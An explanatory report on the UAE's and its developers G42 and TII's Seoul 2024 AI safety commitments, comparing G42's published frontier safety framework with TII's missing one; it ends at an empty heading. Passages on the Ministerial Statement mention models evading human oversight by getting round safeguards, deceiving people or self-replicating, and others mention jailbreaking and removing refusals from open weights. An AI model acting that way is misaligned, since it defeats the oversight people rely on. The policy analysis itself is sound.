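# The UAE's signature of the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI safety

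## What the UAE and its two AI developers signed in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On 21 May, two Abu Dhabi organisations, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), joined 14 other AI developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from their models. On 22 May, the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Neither document created legal duties, but the two developers promised much more than their government did, and their commitments came with a deadline.

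### Bletchley Park and the two developers

The Seoul summit followed the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There 28 countries, including the UAE, the United States and China, joined the EU in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding it, while allowing that national policies might differ. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, attended and is pictured with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in McElroy (2023), *Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems*. The countries did not identify the risks in any detail at Bletchley, as The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*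 (2024) pointed out, and left that for Seoul.

G42 is an AI and cloud computing group with close ties to the state. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, whom an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) identified as the UAE's national security adviser. Peng Xiao, its chief executive, still held the post in October 2026 (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month before the Seoul summit. The Abu Dhabi Media Office calls Microsoft a minority shareholder and lists Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as a board member. By then G42 had sided with the United States over China. Peng said in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides," and the group said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because of American concerns.

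TII is a research institute wholly owned by the UAE government. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UAE Hold AI Infrastructure and Semiconductor Investment Forum* counts it among the country's government research bodies. TII makes the Falcon family of language models, and its chief executive in May 2024 was Najwa Aaraj.

### The Ministerial Statement

The statement the UAE government signed has a preamble, three parts on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and a closing part called "Way Forward". How strongly each paragraph commits the signatories depends mostly on its verb.

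Most of the safety part relies on "recognize", the weakest of the important verbs. In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognize their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models) that is commercially or publicly available in their countries. They also recognize an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning tests that draw on people outside the developer. This role covers only frontier models that developers build in the signer's own jurisdiction and that could pose severe risks. The UAE had two developers on the companies' list, while many of the 27 countries had none, so the sentence on evaluations is more relevant to the UAE than to most of the others. But recognizing a role is not promising to perform it, so a country could write no framework and arrange no evaluation without contradicting paragraph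 1.2.

Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 go further than Bletchley because they describe what a severe risk would look like. Under paragraph 1.3, a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 covers models that might evade human oversight by getting round their safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies and alters itself without human approval. The ministers recognize that such abilities could pose severe risks, and they acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these models. Misalignment here means a model pursuing ends its makers did not intend. These are statements of opinion, but they put the UAE on record as treating loss of control over AI as a matter for governments. The passage adds no binding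 law. The ministers affirm the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the biological weapons convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, in line with each state's existing obligations.

"Plan to" is stronger, because it announces an intention to act. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They would do this through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks; the UK and the US had set up the first ones around the time of Bletchley. Because the wording allows a country without an institute to take part through another body of its choice, the UAE did not promise to found one.

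Paragraph W3, which comes closest to a deliverable, uses the same verb. The ministers plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to those thresholds. The paragraph ends with only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

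The strongest verb the ministers apply to safety is "resolve". In paragraph W2 they resolve to work together on future evidence-based reports on AI risk, following the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had just published. The ministers use stronger wording outside the safety part of the Statement, where they "are committed to" an environment that favours AI innovation (2.3), to AI education (3.2) and to supporting advances in AI technology (3.3). They do not commit themselves to anything in paragraphs 1.1 to 1.6.

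The Statement is not binding. It does not use the word "shall" or provide for ratification. No body receives reports from the signers or checks what they have done, and a government that does nothing faces no consequence. The British hosts described the result more boldly. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release of 22 May 2024, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" and said they had "committed to" working with companies on safeguards. The first phrase overstates paragraph W3, and the second describes as a commitment something the ministers only acknowledged. The UAE's later record should be judged against the Statement itself, which is less demanding than the press release suggests.

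### The leaders' texts, which the UAE did not sign

The UAE is not party to two other documents that a smaller group of governments agreed by video conference the day before the ministers met. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU agreed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

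The annex is the more practical of the two. Its parties intend to coordinate their work on AI safety science, which might include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building evaluations together. They also state a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The annex is as voluntary as the Ministerial Statement, but *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted the plan for safety institutes to work as a network among the summit's substantive outcomes. The UAE was not a party to the annex, though it signed up to a looser version of the same idea in paragraph 1.6 of the Ministerial Statement.

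The evidence suggests that the UAE's name is missing because the hosts did not invite it to the session, not because it refused to sign. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that attendance was by invitation. On 20 May the South Korean presidential office told reporters that the national leaders it had invited were those of the Group of Seven, Singapore and Australia. The Korea Times reported this, as did the Associated Press in *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), published by Michigan Public. The UAE is also absent from the attendance record of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

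The guest list was also carried over from Bletchley, where the same ten countries and the EU had held a closed session on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports the results of that session. The UAE was therefore already outside the inner group six months before Seoul. A South Korean official, explaining why China was not invited, said that the hosts had discussed invitations "mainly among those who attended last year's summit", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. This explanation makes more sense if the official meant the closed session, since China and the UAE both attended the Bletchley summit.

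No source records the hosts discussing the UAE's case, so a failed private approach remains possible. But sixteen other countries that signed the Ministerial Statement are also missing from the Declaration, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, and there is no sign that the UAE objected to the Declaration's contents. In the Declaration, the leaders acknowledge the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a group of countries that support a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The UAE had joined that group two weeks earlier, according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024).

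### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The developers' text is more exacting. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the central ones together form a procedure.

First, a developer assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them, and checks how close its models are to crossing one. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under paragraph III, it explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or guarding unreleased weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Under paragraph IV, the organisations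 "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds.

That last promise drew most of the attention, and it depends entirely on paragraph II, under which each developer sets its own thresholds. If a developer sets a lax threshold, the promise never constrains it, and if it publishes no threshold, outsiders have nothing to check. The duty to publish therefore matters most in practice. The signers promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they find, measure and limit severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025. G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the summit. No framework from TII has been found.

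The Commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An Abu Dhabi signer whose best model trails the leaders could therefore argue that the duties on testing and thresholds do not apply to it. The argument is weaker for the duty to publish a safety framework. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the press release announcing the Commitments, the UK government wrote that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" where they had not already done so, and it made no exception for developers behind the frontier. An organisation that regarded itself as out of scope also had little reason to sign.

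The other feature is the role of "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a developer has its headquarters. Developers should take input from trusted actors such as these when they set thresholds, and should share with them, as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. A home government is an outsider to a private company in California, but it is much less separate from the Abu Dhabi developers, because TII is a government institute and the country's national security adviser chairs G42. Paragraph VII also requires developers to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the Commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The developer decides whether an exception applies.

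The Commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Bengio welcomed them in the British press release but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep such promises. At Bletchley, four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

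### How the hosts and the signers presented it

The British government treated the UAE signatures as evidence of the agreement's international reach. Officials mentioned the Middle East in the headline of their 21 May announcement and wrote in the summary that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised not to release models that were too risky. In the opening lines, they named the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and TII ahead of far larger American firms.

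Both Abu Dhabi organisations supplied a statement for the announcement. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance", which is close to what G42 had signed. Aaraj's statement for TII was more general. She said that trustworthiness and safety must stay at the core of the technology, and described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models", but did not mention thresholds or a framework. Her remark about open source is in slight tension with paragraph IV. The Commitments do not forbid publishing a model's weights, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so TII would have to decide whether a model crosses a threshold before releasing it.

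The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National covered the developers' pledge the same day in a report by Stickings (2024), *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*. The government's signature a day later is much less well documented. The UK government's official participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes the UAE, G42 and TII but no individuals, and no public source identifies the UAE's representative. By contrast, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit* (2024) named the kingdom's representative, the head of its data and AI authority, and described the joint statement.

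There is no known UAE government statement about signing. The UAE had an obvious occasion to make one within a week, when its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, paid a state visit to Seoul on 28 and 29 May. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Joint Statement between the Republic of Korea and the United Arab Emirates* (2024) covers 19 numbered topics, from nuclear energy to railways. It mentions AI once, alongside 5G, as a field for cooperation and investment. The two presidents did not mention the summit or AI safety in it.

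## G42: a published safety framework and its record

G42 met the only Seoul commitment with a deadline by publishing its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, where it presented the framework. In its announcement, G42 (2025) said it had help shaping the text from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, which studies how AI developers manage risk. Both organisations have since compared the framework with those of other developers, so neither comparison is fully independent.

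### How the framework works

The framework is based on two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which G42 has to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both definitions. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new ones with "substantially greater potential for damage". It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks on computer systems and so cause critical damage.

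Neither definition includes a number, so G42 has to judge for itself what counts as critical damage. The American developer xAI, by comparison, will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That may be a poor measure of danger, but an outsider could check it.

G42 pairs the thresholds with two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. Deployment levels set how well a released model must resist misuse, including "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Security levels set how well G42 must protect the model's weights from theft.

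| Level | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards, because the model has minimal hazardous capabilities | No new safeguards; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | The weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe from concerted, state-supported theft |
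| 4 | The model resists concerted, state-supported attempts at misuse | The weights are safe from concerted, state-supported theft |

The upper security levels are hard to tell apart. State-sponsored thieves already appear at level 2, and the standards for levels 3 and 4 use almost the same words. The summary page on G42's website gives slightly more detail. It lists access controls and simulated attacks at level 2, encryption and multi-party access controls at level 3, and only "maximum security measures" at level 4. Google DeepMind avoids the problem by tying its security levels to a published scale from the research organisation RAND.

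A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. G42 named four members in February 2025. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, led the board. The others were Adele O'Herlihy, the head of the responsible AI team, Martin Edelman, the group's top lawyer, and Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk. The board reviews G42's most capable models for compliance, investigates reported breaches and prepares a plan for responding to them. It refers serious breaches to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves any change to the framework. All four board members are G42 executives, though G42 described these arrangements as "independent governance mechanisms". Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that houses the group's safety-testing tools.

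G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up the governance bodies and basic security and define dangerous capabilities. In the next six, it would expand safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). From the end of the first year, it would make continuous improvements and work more with outsiders. If the schedule started at publication, the last phase began in February 2026.

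### A model that nears the biological threshold

Suppose G42 is training a language model that has become unusually good at biology. G42 first runs a preliminary evaluation, using public and in-house benchmarks relevant to biological weapons. If the model scores lower on the public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have judged to be definitively below the threshold, the framework lets G42 presume that its own model is below it too.

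This is reasonable for a developer behind the frontier, which would otherwise repeat expensive tests on a weaker model. But it makes G42's conclusion depend on someone else's evaluation. It also becomes less useful as the leading models improve, because a model close to having dangerous capabilities cannot serve as the safe comparison. METR notes that OpenAI had already described some of its models, before it added safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

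If the preliminary results cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 carries out in-depth evaluations. Its testers try to find the most the model can do by varying the prompts, fine-tuning the model (training it further for the task), giving it software tools and working around its refusals. They may also test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language. Specialised biological design tools are harder to evaluate, and G42 acknowledges in the framework that there is less research on how to do so.

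If the model has crossed the threshold, G42 must bring it up to the required levels of safeguards. These appear to be level 2 on both scales, since the framework gives level 3 as an example of what a later, more advanced threshold would require. Before deployment, G42 would add real-time monitoring, filters on users' prompts and detection of unusual behaviour. It would also restrict access to the weights and test its defences with simulated attacks. It could not publish the weights, because a model that anyone can download cannot meet a standard for preventing theft. G42 would also have to revise the framework to define the next threshold.

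Under the halting rule, G42 must restrict the model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary deployment level, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary security level.

This is looser than the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all when its risks stay above the threshold. G42 could withhold the model from the public but still deploy it to selected customers. That might be safe enough with a small group of vetted users, but G42 decides whether it is. G42 also does not have to stop making the model more capable if the safeguards against misuse fail, as long as the weights are secure.

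### Risks outside the thresholds

G42's thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not chemical weapons or loss of control, both of which the ministers had named in Seoul.

The omission of chemistry from the framework's thresholds looks like loose drafting, because G42 evidently had chemical weapons in mind. The standard for deployment level 2 refers to advice on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the framework, G42 also launched a public testing platform, the X-Risks Leaderboard, to measure models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Yet under the framework's rules, a model that was dangerous only in chemistry would not cross either threshold, so it would not trigger the extra safeguards.

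G42's publicity went further than its framework on autonomy. In the announcement, G42 said its thresholds would assess "autonomous decision-making risks", and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) also listed autonomous operations among the areas covered. However, G42's summary page lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". The passage METR quotes from the framework names only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and METR credits G42 with only those two. G42 still repeated the claim about autonomous decision-making in October 2025.

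The Commitments let each developer choose its own thresholds, so G42 did not break them by leaving autonomy out. Among other developers, Naver of South Korea covers loss of control, and Microsoft has a category for advanced autonomy that includes automated AI research. G42 could fairly answer that its models are unlikely to be the first to acquire such abilities, but the same is true of biological weapons, for which it did set a threshold.

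### How the framework compares

METR reviewed twelve frameworks and found that six, including G42's, contain all nine elements it looks for, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. METR describes the documents' contents without grading them, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%. Anthropic had the top score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and transparency, G42 scored 38% against a median of 20%.

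Third place therefore means the framework was better than most in a weak group. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, more than twice G42's total. Some of the weaknesses were common across the industry. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, so G42 apparently got little credit on that criterion for its chief responsible AI officer.

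The ranking calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework. The criteria follow a risk-management scheme that SaferAI's researchers had helped develop, so a framework written with SaferAI's advice might fit them unusually well. However, Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each developer on each criterion, so readers can check G42's scores.

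A more basic limit is that the study scores written promises, not conduct. A developer earns credit for promising an audit whether or not the audit takes place. This matters especially for G42, whose best-known result is on governance and whose governance promises include yearly outside reviews.

### What G42 has delivered since

G42 promised an external review every year, so the first was due by about February 2026. The framework provides for a review of the document's "adequacy", meaning whether the rules are good enough, but G42's announcement said the annual reviews would "ensure compliance", which would mean checking whether the company follows the rules. Outsiders would learn much more from a compliance review.

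No published review of either kind has been found. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published in October, eight months after the framework, refers to the audits in the future tense ("we will conduct annual external governance audits to ensure compliance"). G42 did not promise in the announcement to publish the reviewers' findings, so a private review may have taken place, but nothing found in public shows that the company has kept its promise.

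G42 kept another promise, at least for 2025, by publishing the transparency report. It said it intended to update the report annually, so a second edition would have been due around October 2026, but none has been found.

In the 2025 edition, G42 describes risk assessments before development and before deployment, a checklist of more than forty questions for AI it buys, and a new repository that tracks every model from the design phase. It reports that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks and ethics. It also sets out 23 initiatives for putting its principles into practice, including external auditing, and says that many are under way and the rest are scheduled.

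G42 discloses much less about severe risk. It gives no results from testing any model against the biological or cyber threshold, and does not say how close its models have come to either. Readers cannot tell whether G42 relied on the shortcut for weaker models or ran the in-depth evaluations. In February, G42 had said the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments", but the published version describes how G42 assesses risk without giving the results of those assessments.

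By October, G42 was also describing a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee in place of the governance board. The committee approves frontier models and other high-risk uses of AI before deployment. Its compliance and incident duties are similar to the board's, so it may be the same body with a wider remit. But G42 does not explain the change or name the members, and it gives the committee a different name elsewhere in the report.

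The X-Risks Leaderboard, which G42 presented in February as the way to put the framework into practice, could have supplied some of the missing numbers. The company's October report, its main account of its safety work for 2025, has no results from this tool, which G42 built to measure severe risks. Its passage on G42's contributions to AI evaluation describes leaderboards for medical and Arabic models, but the report never mentions X-Risks. The platform's later state is unclear, and the omission does not show that G42 closed or neglected it.

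Safety results could also appear in model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model. G42 wrote in October 2025 that it was still adding responsible-AI information to its cards, which until then had been mainly technical. The transparency report includes no dangerous-capability results from those cards, and it is unclear whether G42 has published such results with individual models.

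No revision of the framework has come to light either. In May 2026, G42's website still offered the document for download without mentioning a new version. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 of its framework and OpenAI on version 2. G42 promised to update its framework if a model reached a threshold, so the lack of a revision is consistent with no model having reached one. As far as the public record shows, autonomy and manipulation are still only possible additions.

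### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which was started by the chipmaker Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The alliance set out to build an "open defense stack for agents" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*), meaning shared models, tools and techniques that organisations can use to protect software and AI agents from attack. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on infrastructure they control.

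There is no evidence that joining the alliance gave G42 a new safety duty. The alliance's stated aims concern defence against attackers and do not require members to test their own models for dangerous abilities, set thresholds or submit to a review. Shared defences could still reduce the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, including attacks that use other developers' models.

Membership may also put G42 in conflict with its own framework. Peng Xiao, its chief executive, said on joining that "frontier open models are essential", but the framework allows open release only for models with minimal hazardous capabilities. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. If G42 built such a model and found that it had crossed the cyber threshold, the company would have to choose between publishing the weights and following its framework.

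## The Technology Innovation Institute: no safety framework found

TII made the same promise as G42, with a deadline of the Paris summit in February 2025. As far as the public record shows, it had still not published a safety framework by early December 2026, almost 22 months later.

### Who has published and who has not

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes the frameworks that signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published. In early December 2025, it listed TII among six signatories without one. The others were 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the United States and Mistral AI from France. Of the twenty organisations that had signed by then, twelve had published a framework. The remaining two were intermediate cases, as Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices and IBM had summarised its existing practices.

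The best evidence for 2026 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks. Zhu set out to collect every public version of every framework that developers issued after the Seoul summit. The collection includes documents dated as late as July 2026 and covers the same twelve developers as METR's index, so TII is again absent. Zhu was tracking changes to known frameworks and could have missed an obscure TII document. That seems unlikely, because a developer that had kept its promise would have good reason to publicise it.

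*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour their commitment. But its count of published frameworks dates from December 2025, so it does not cover the following year.

The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors technology companies, made an earlier check just after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gave each of the 16 original signatories a letter grade, based on the nonprofit's opinion of each policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. In a press release of 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, that six organisations had an F, and that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations'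 telecommunications agency, ITU, divides those ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

The press release does not give the grades of TII or G42. TII had published nothing, so it must have been among the ten, and it was probably one of the six with an F. G42's grade is harder to guess, because it had published on time but The Midas Project thought even the best frameworks had vague thresholds.

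### The Falcon models

TII had once been close to the front of the field. In September 2023, it released Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, then among the largest anyone could download. TII ranked it just behind OpenAI's GPT-4.

By the time of the Seoul summit, TII had turned to much smaller models. It released Falcon 2, with 11 billion parameters, the week before it signed the Commitments. The Falcon 3 family followed in December 2024, with up to 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 in May 2025, with up to 34 billion. Meanwhile, Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released one with 671 billion that December.

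Size is only a rough guide to ability. TII designed the newer Falcon models to perform well for their size, and it reported that the largest Falcon-H1 matched open models about twice as big. That still put Falcon-H1 level with other developers' mid-sized models and behind the best models of 2025.

TII's releases of October 2026 were more specialised. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a language model for the Emirati dialect and culture. A day later, *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech-recognition model. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported the launch of three models, including Falcon-Emirati, in *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). These products serve Arabic speakers, whose language the largest developers have often neglected, and don't suggest that TII was trying to overtake those developers.

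Falcon 2, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 have open weights. TII's licence for them is modelled on Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but adds an acceptable-use policy that prohibits unlawful uses and some others. Within those limits, users can modify the models and build products on them.

It is unclear how far TII tests Falcon models for severe risks before release. Benchmark scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge don't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Even good safety results for one model would not replace a framework, which has to set out in advance what results would be unacceptable and how TII would respond to them.

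### Did a developer behind the frontier owe a framework?

A defender of TII could argue that the Commitments required very little of it, because no Falcon model since the signing has clearly matched the most advanced models. This argument holds for most of the individual duties. For example, if Falcon-H1 was not a frontier model, TII did not break the Commitments by releasing it without first measuring it against a threshold for severe risk.

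The argument that TII is behind the leading developers works much less well for the promise to publish a safety framework, which had a deadline. TII's newest model was already well behind the leaders when TII signed by name, so if being behind excused a developer from publishing, the signature meant almost nothing from the start.

Other developers published safety frameworks even though they were not at the front of the field. Naver's framework is dated 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the signing, according to Zhu's list of documents. The Canadian company Cohere published its framework on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit. G42 had published its own, which includes the shortcut for weaker models, a few days earlier.

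The standard for a published framework was not very high either. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. It counted Cohere's framework even though that document was mostly about harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, not catastrophes. TII could therefore have got off METR's list of missing frameworks by publishing a fairly modest document.

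A July 2024 policy from the American start-up Magic shows what a suitable document might look like. It describes several dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and commits Magic to detailed tests for them before it deploys "frontier coding models". Magic tied this commitment to a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A coding score is a crude signal of danger, particularly in biology. But this approach requires very little of a trailing developer until its models improve, and outsiders can see when the heavier duties begin. METR also offers an example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which it describes as illustrative, so TII could have worked from existing documents.

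A deeper problem with relying on the definition is that it compares a model with its rivals, whereas the model's danger depends on what it can do. OpenAI found that o1-preview, a model it released in 2024, could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. A developer two years behind OpenAI would reach that level two years later and still not count as a frontier developer. If stronger models were already free to download, the developer's model might add little danger, which is a reasonable argument for lighter duties. The developer would still need some document, because someone has to check whether that argument holds for each new model.

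A developer may also change its mind about what the Commitments require. The text allows organisations' approaches to evolve, but commits the organisations to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates" (AGORA holds a copy). If TII had concluded that the Commitments no longer required a framework, or never had, a short public note would have been the natural way to say so.

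No such note or other explanation from TII has been found. Its leaders do talk about safety in general terms. In Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, Ray O Johnson, whom the magazine identifies as TII's chief executive, said that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The article presents TII's work as including AI safety and evaluation, and describes the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit set up to promote open-source AI, as following global best practices. It mentions neither the Seoul Commitments nor a safety framework.

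Published frameworks may do little to bind companies. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment. Meta, for instance, replaced its framework in early 2025 without giving the file a new version number, and the new text no longer covered models that matched the frontier without exceeding it. But Zhu could catch that change because Meta had published both texts. TII has given outsiders nothing to compare, so they can't tell whether its standards are strict, lax or getting weaker.

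### Mistral and IBM

The lapse is not unique to the UAE, since the eight signatories without a full framework come from five countries. The UAE, South Korea and the United States each have signatories both with and without a full framework.

Mistral's case is probably worse than TII's. Its leading model of July 2024 had 123 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the largest Falcon-H1, and Mistral competes much more directly with the big American developers. It would therefore have a harder time arguing that its models were too weak to count. Mistral passed up another chance to explain itself in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine AI companies and sent each a survey to supplement the public record. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral was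 one of four that did not respond.

IBM did a little better. METR credits it with describing how it already governs AI, though not with a framework for severe risks. Readers can see which procedures IBM says it has and judge what is missing. TII could have described its own procedures without deciding whether it was a frontier developer.

Unlike IBM and Mistral, which are private companies, TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. This counts against TII, because the emirate's government could presumably have asked its own institute for the missing document more easily than the American and French governments could have asked IBM and Mistral.

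### Why open weights raise the stakes

All three developers publish open-weight models, which makes their work before a release more important. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still act after launch. Zhang and colleagues describe how it can watch for suspicious requests and restrict or withdraw access. OpenAI has used monitoring to stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that relied on its models. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the images.

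TII can do neither of these things with a Falcon model that someone has downloaded. If a user gets useful help with a cyberattack from the model, TII can't see or block the requests, because they never pass through its computers. If the model refuses, the user can train it further until it stops refusing. TII could take down the download page, but existing copies would keep working. The acceptable-use policy would give TII grounds for a legal complaint, but TII would first have to learn who the user was.

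So most of the protection has to come from the assessment before release. That assessment should cover what the model can do without its safeguards, since some users will remove them. It also helps if the developer has set its threshold beforehand. Otherwise it must decide how much danger is acceptable only once the model is finished and the launch is close, when it has the most to lose by withholding the model.

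The Commitments' other safety practices are less useful for Falcon models. For example, signatories agree to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which covers a Falcon model only until its weights are released.

Openness also has an advantage for safety. Independent researchers can download a Falcon model and test it for dangerous abilities without asking TII, and they can study it more closely than a model they can reach only through a company's website. This makes up for some of what TII has not published, but the researchers' results come too late to stop a release.

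The Falcon models released so far probably pose little practical risk, given their size and the stronger open models already available. That could change if TII again tried to build models as ambitious as Falcon 180B. It might then have a model that was dangerous to publish, and no one outside the institute would know what test result, if any, would lead it to keep the weights private.

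## What the UAE government did after signing

In the two and a half years after signing the Seoul statement, the UAE government signed at least six more international texts on AI. Only one of them is mainly about severe risks from frontier models, and no UAE law requiring developers to test for such risks is publicly known. The government made its most specific promises to the US government, about where American chips end up and who can use them.

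### The four aims of the Ministerial Statement

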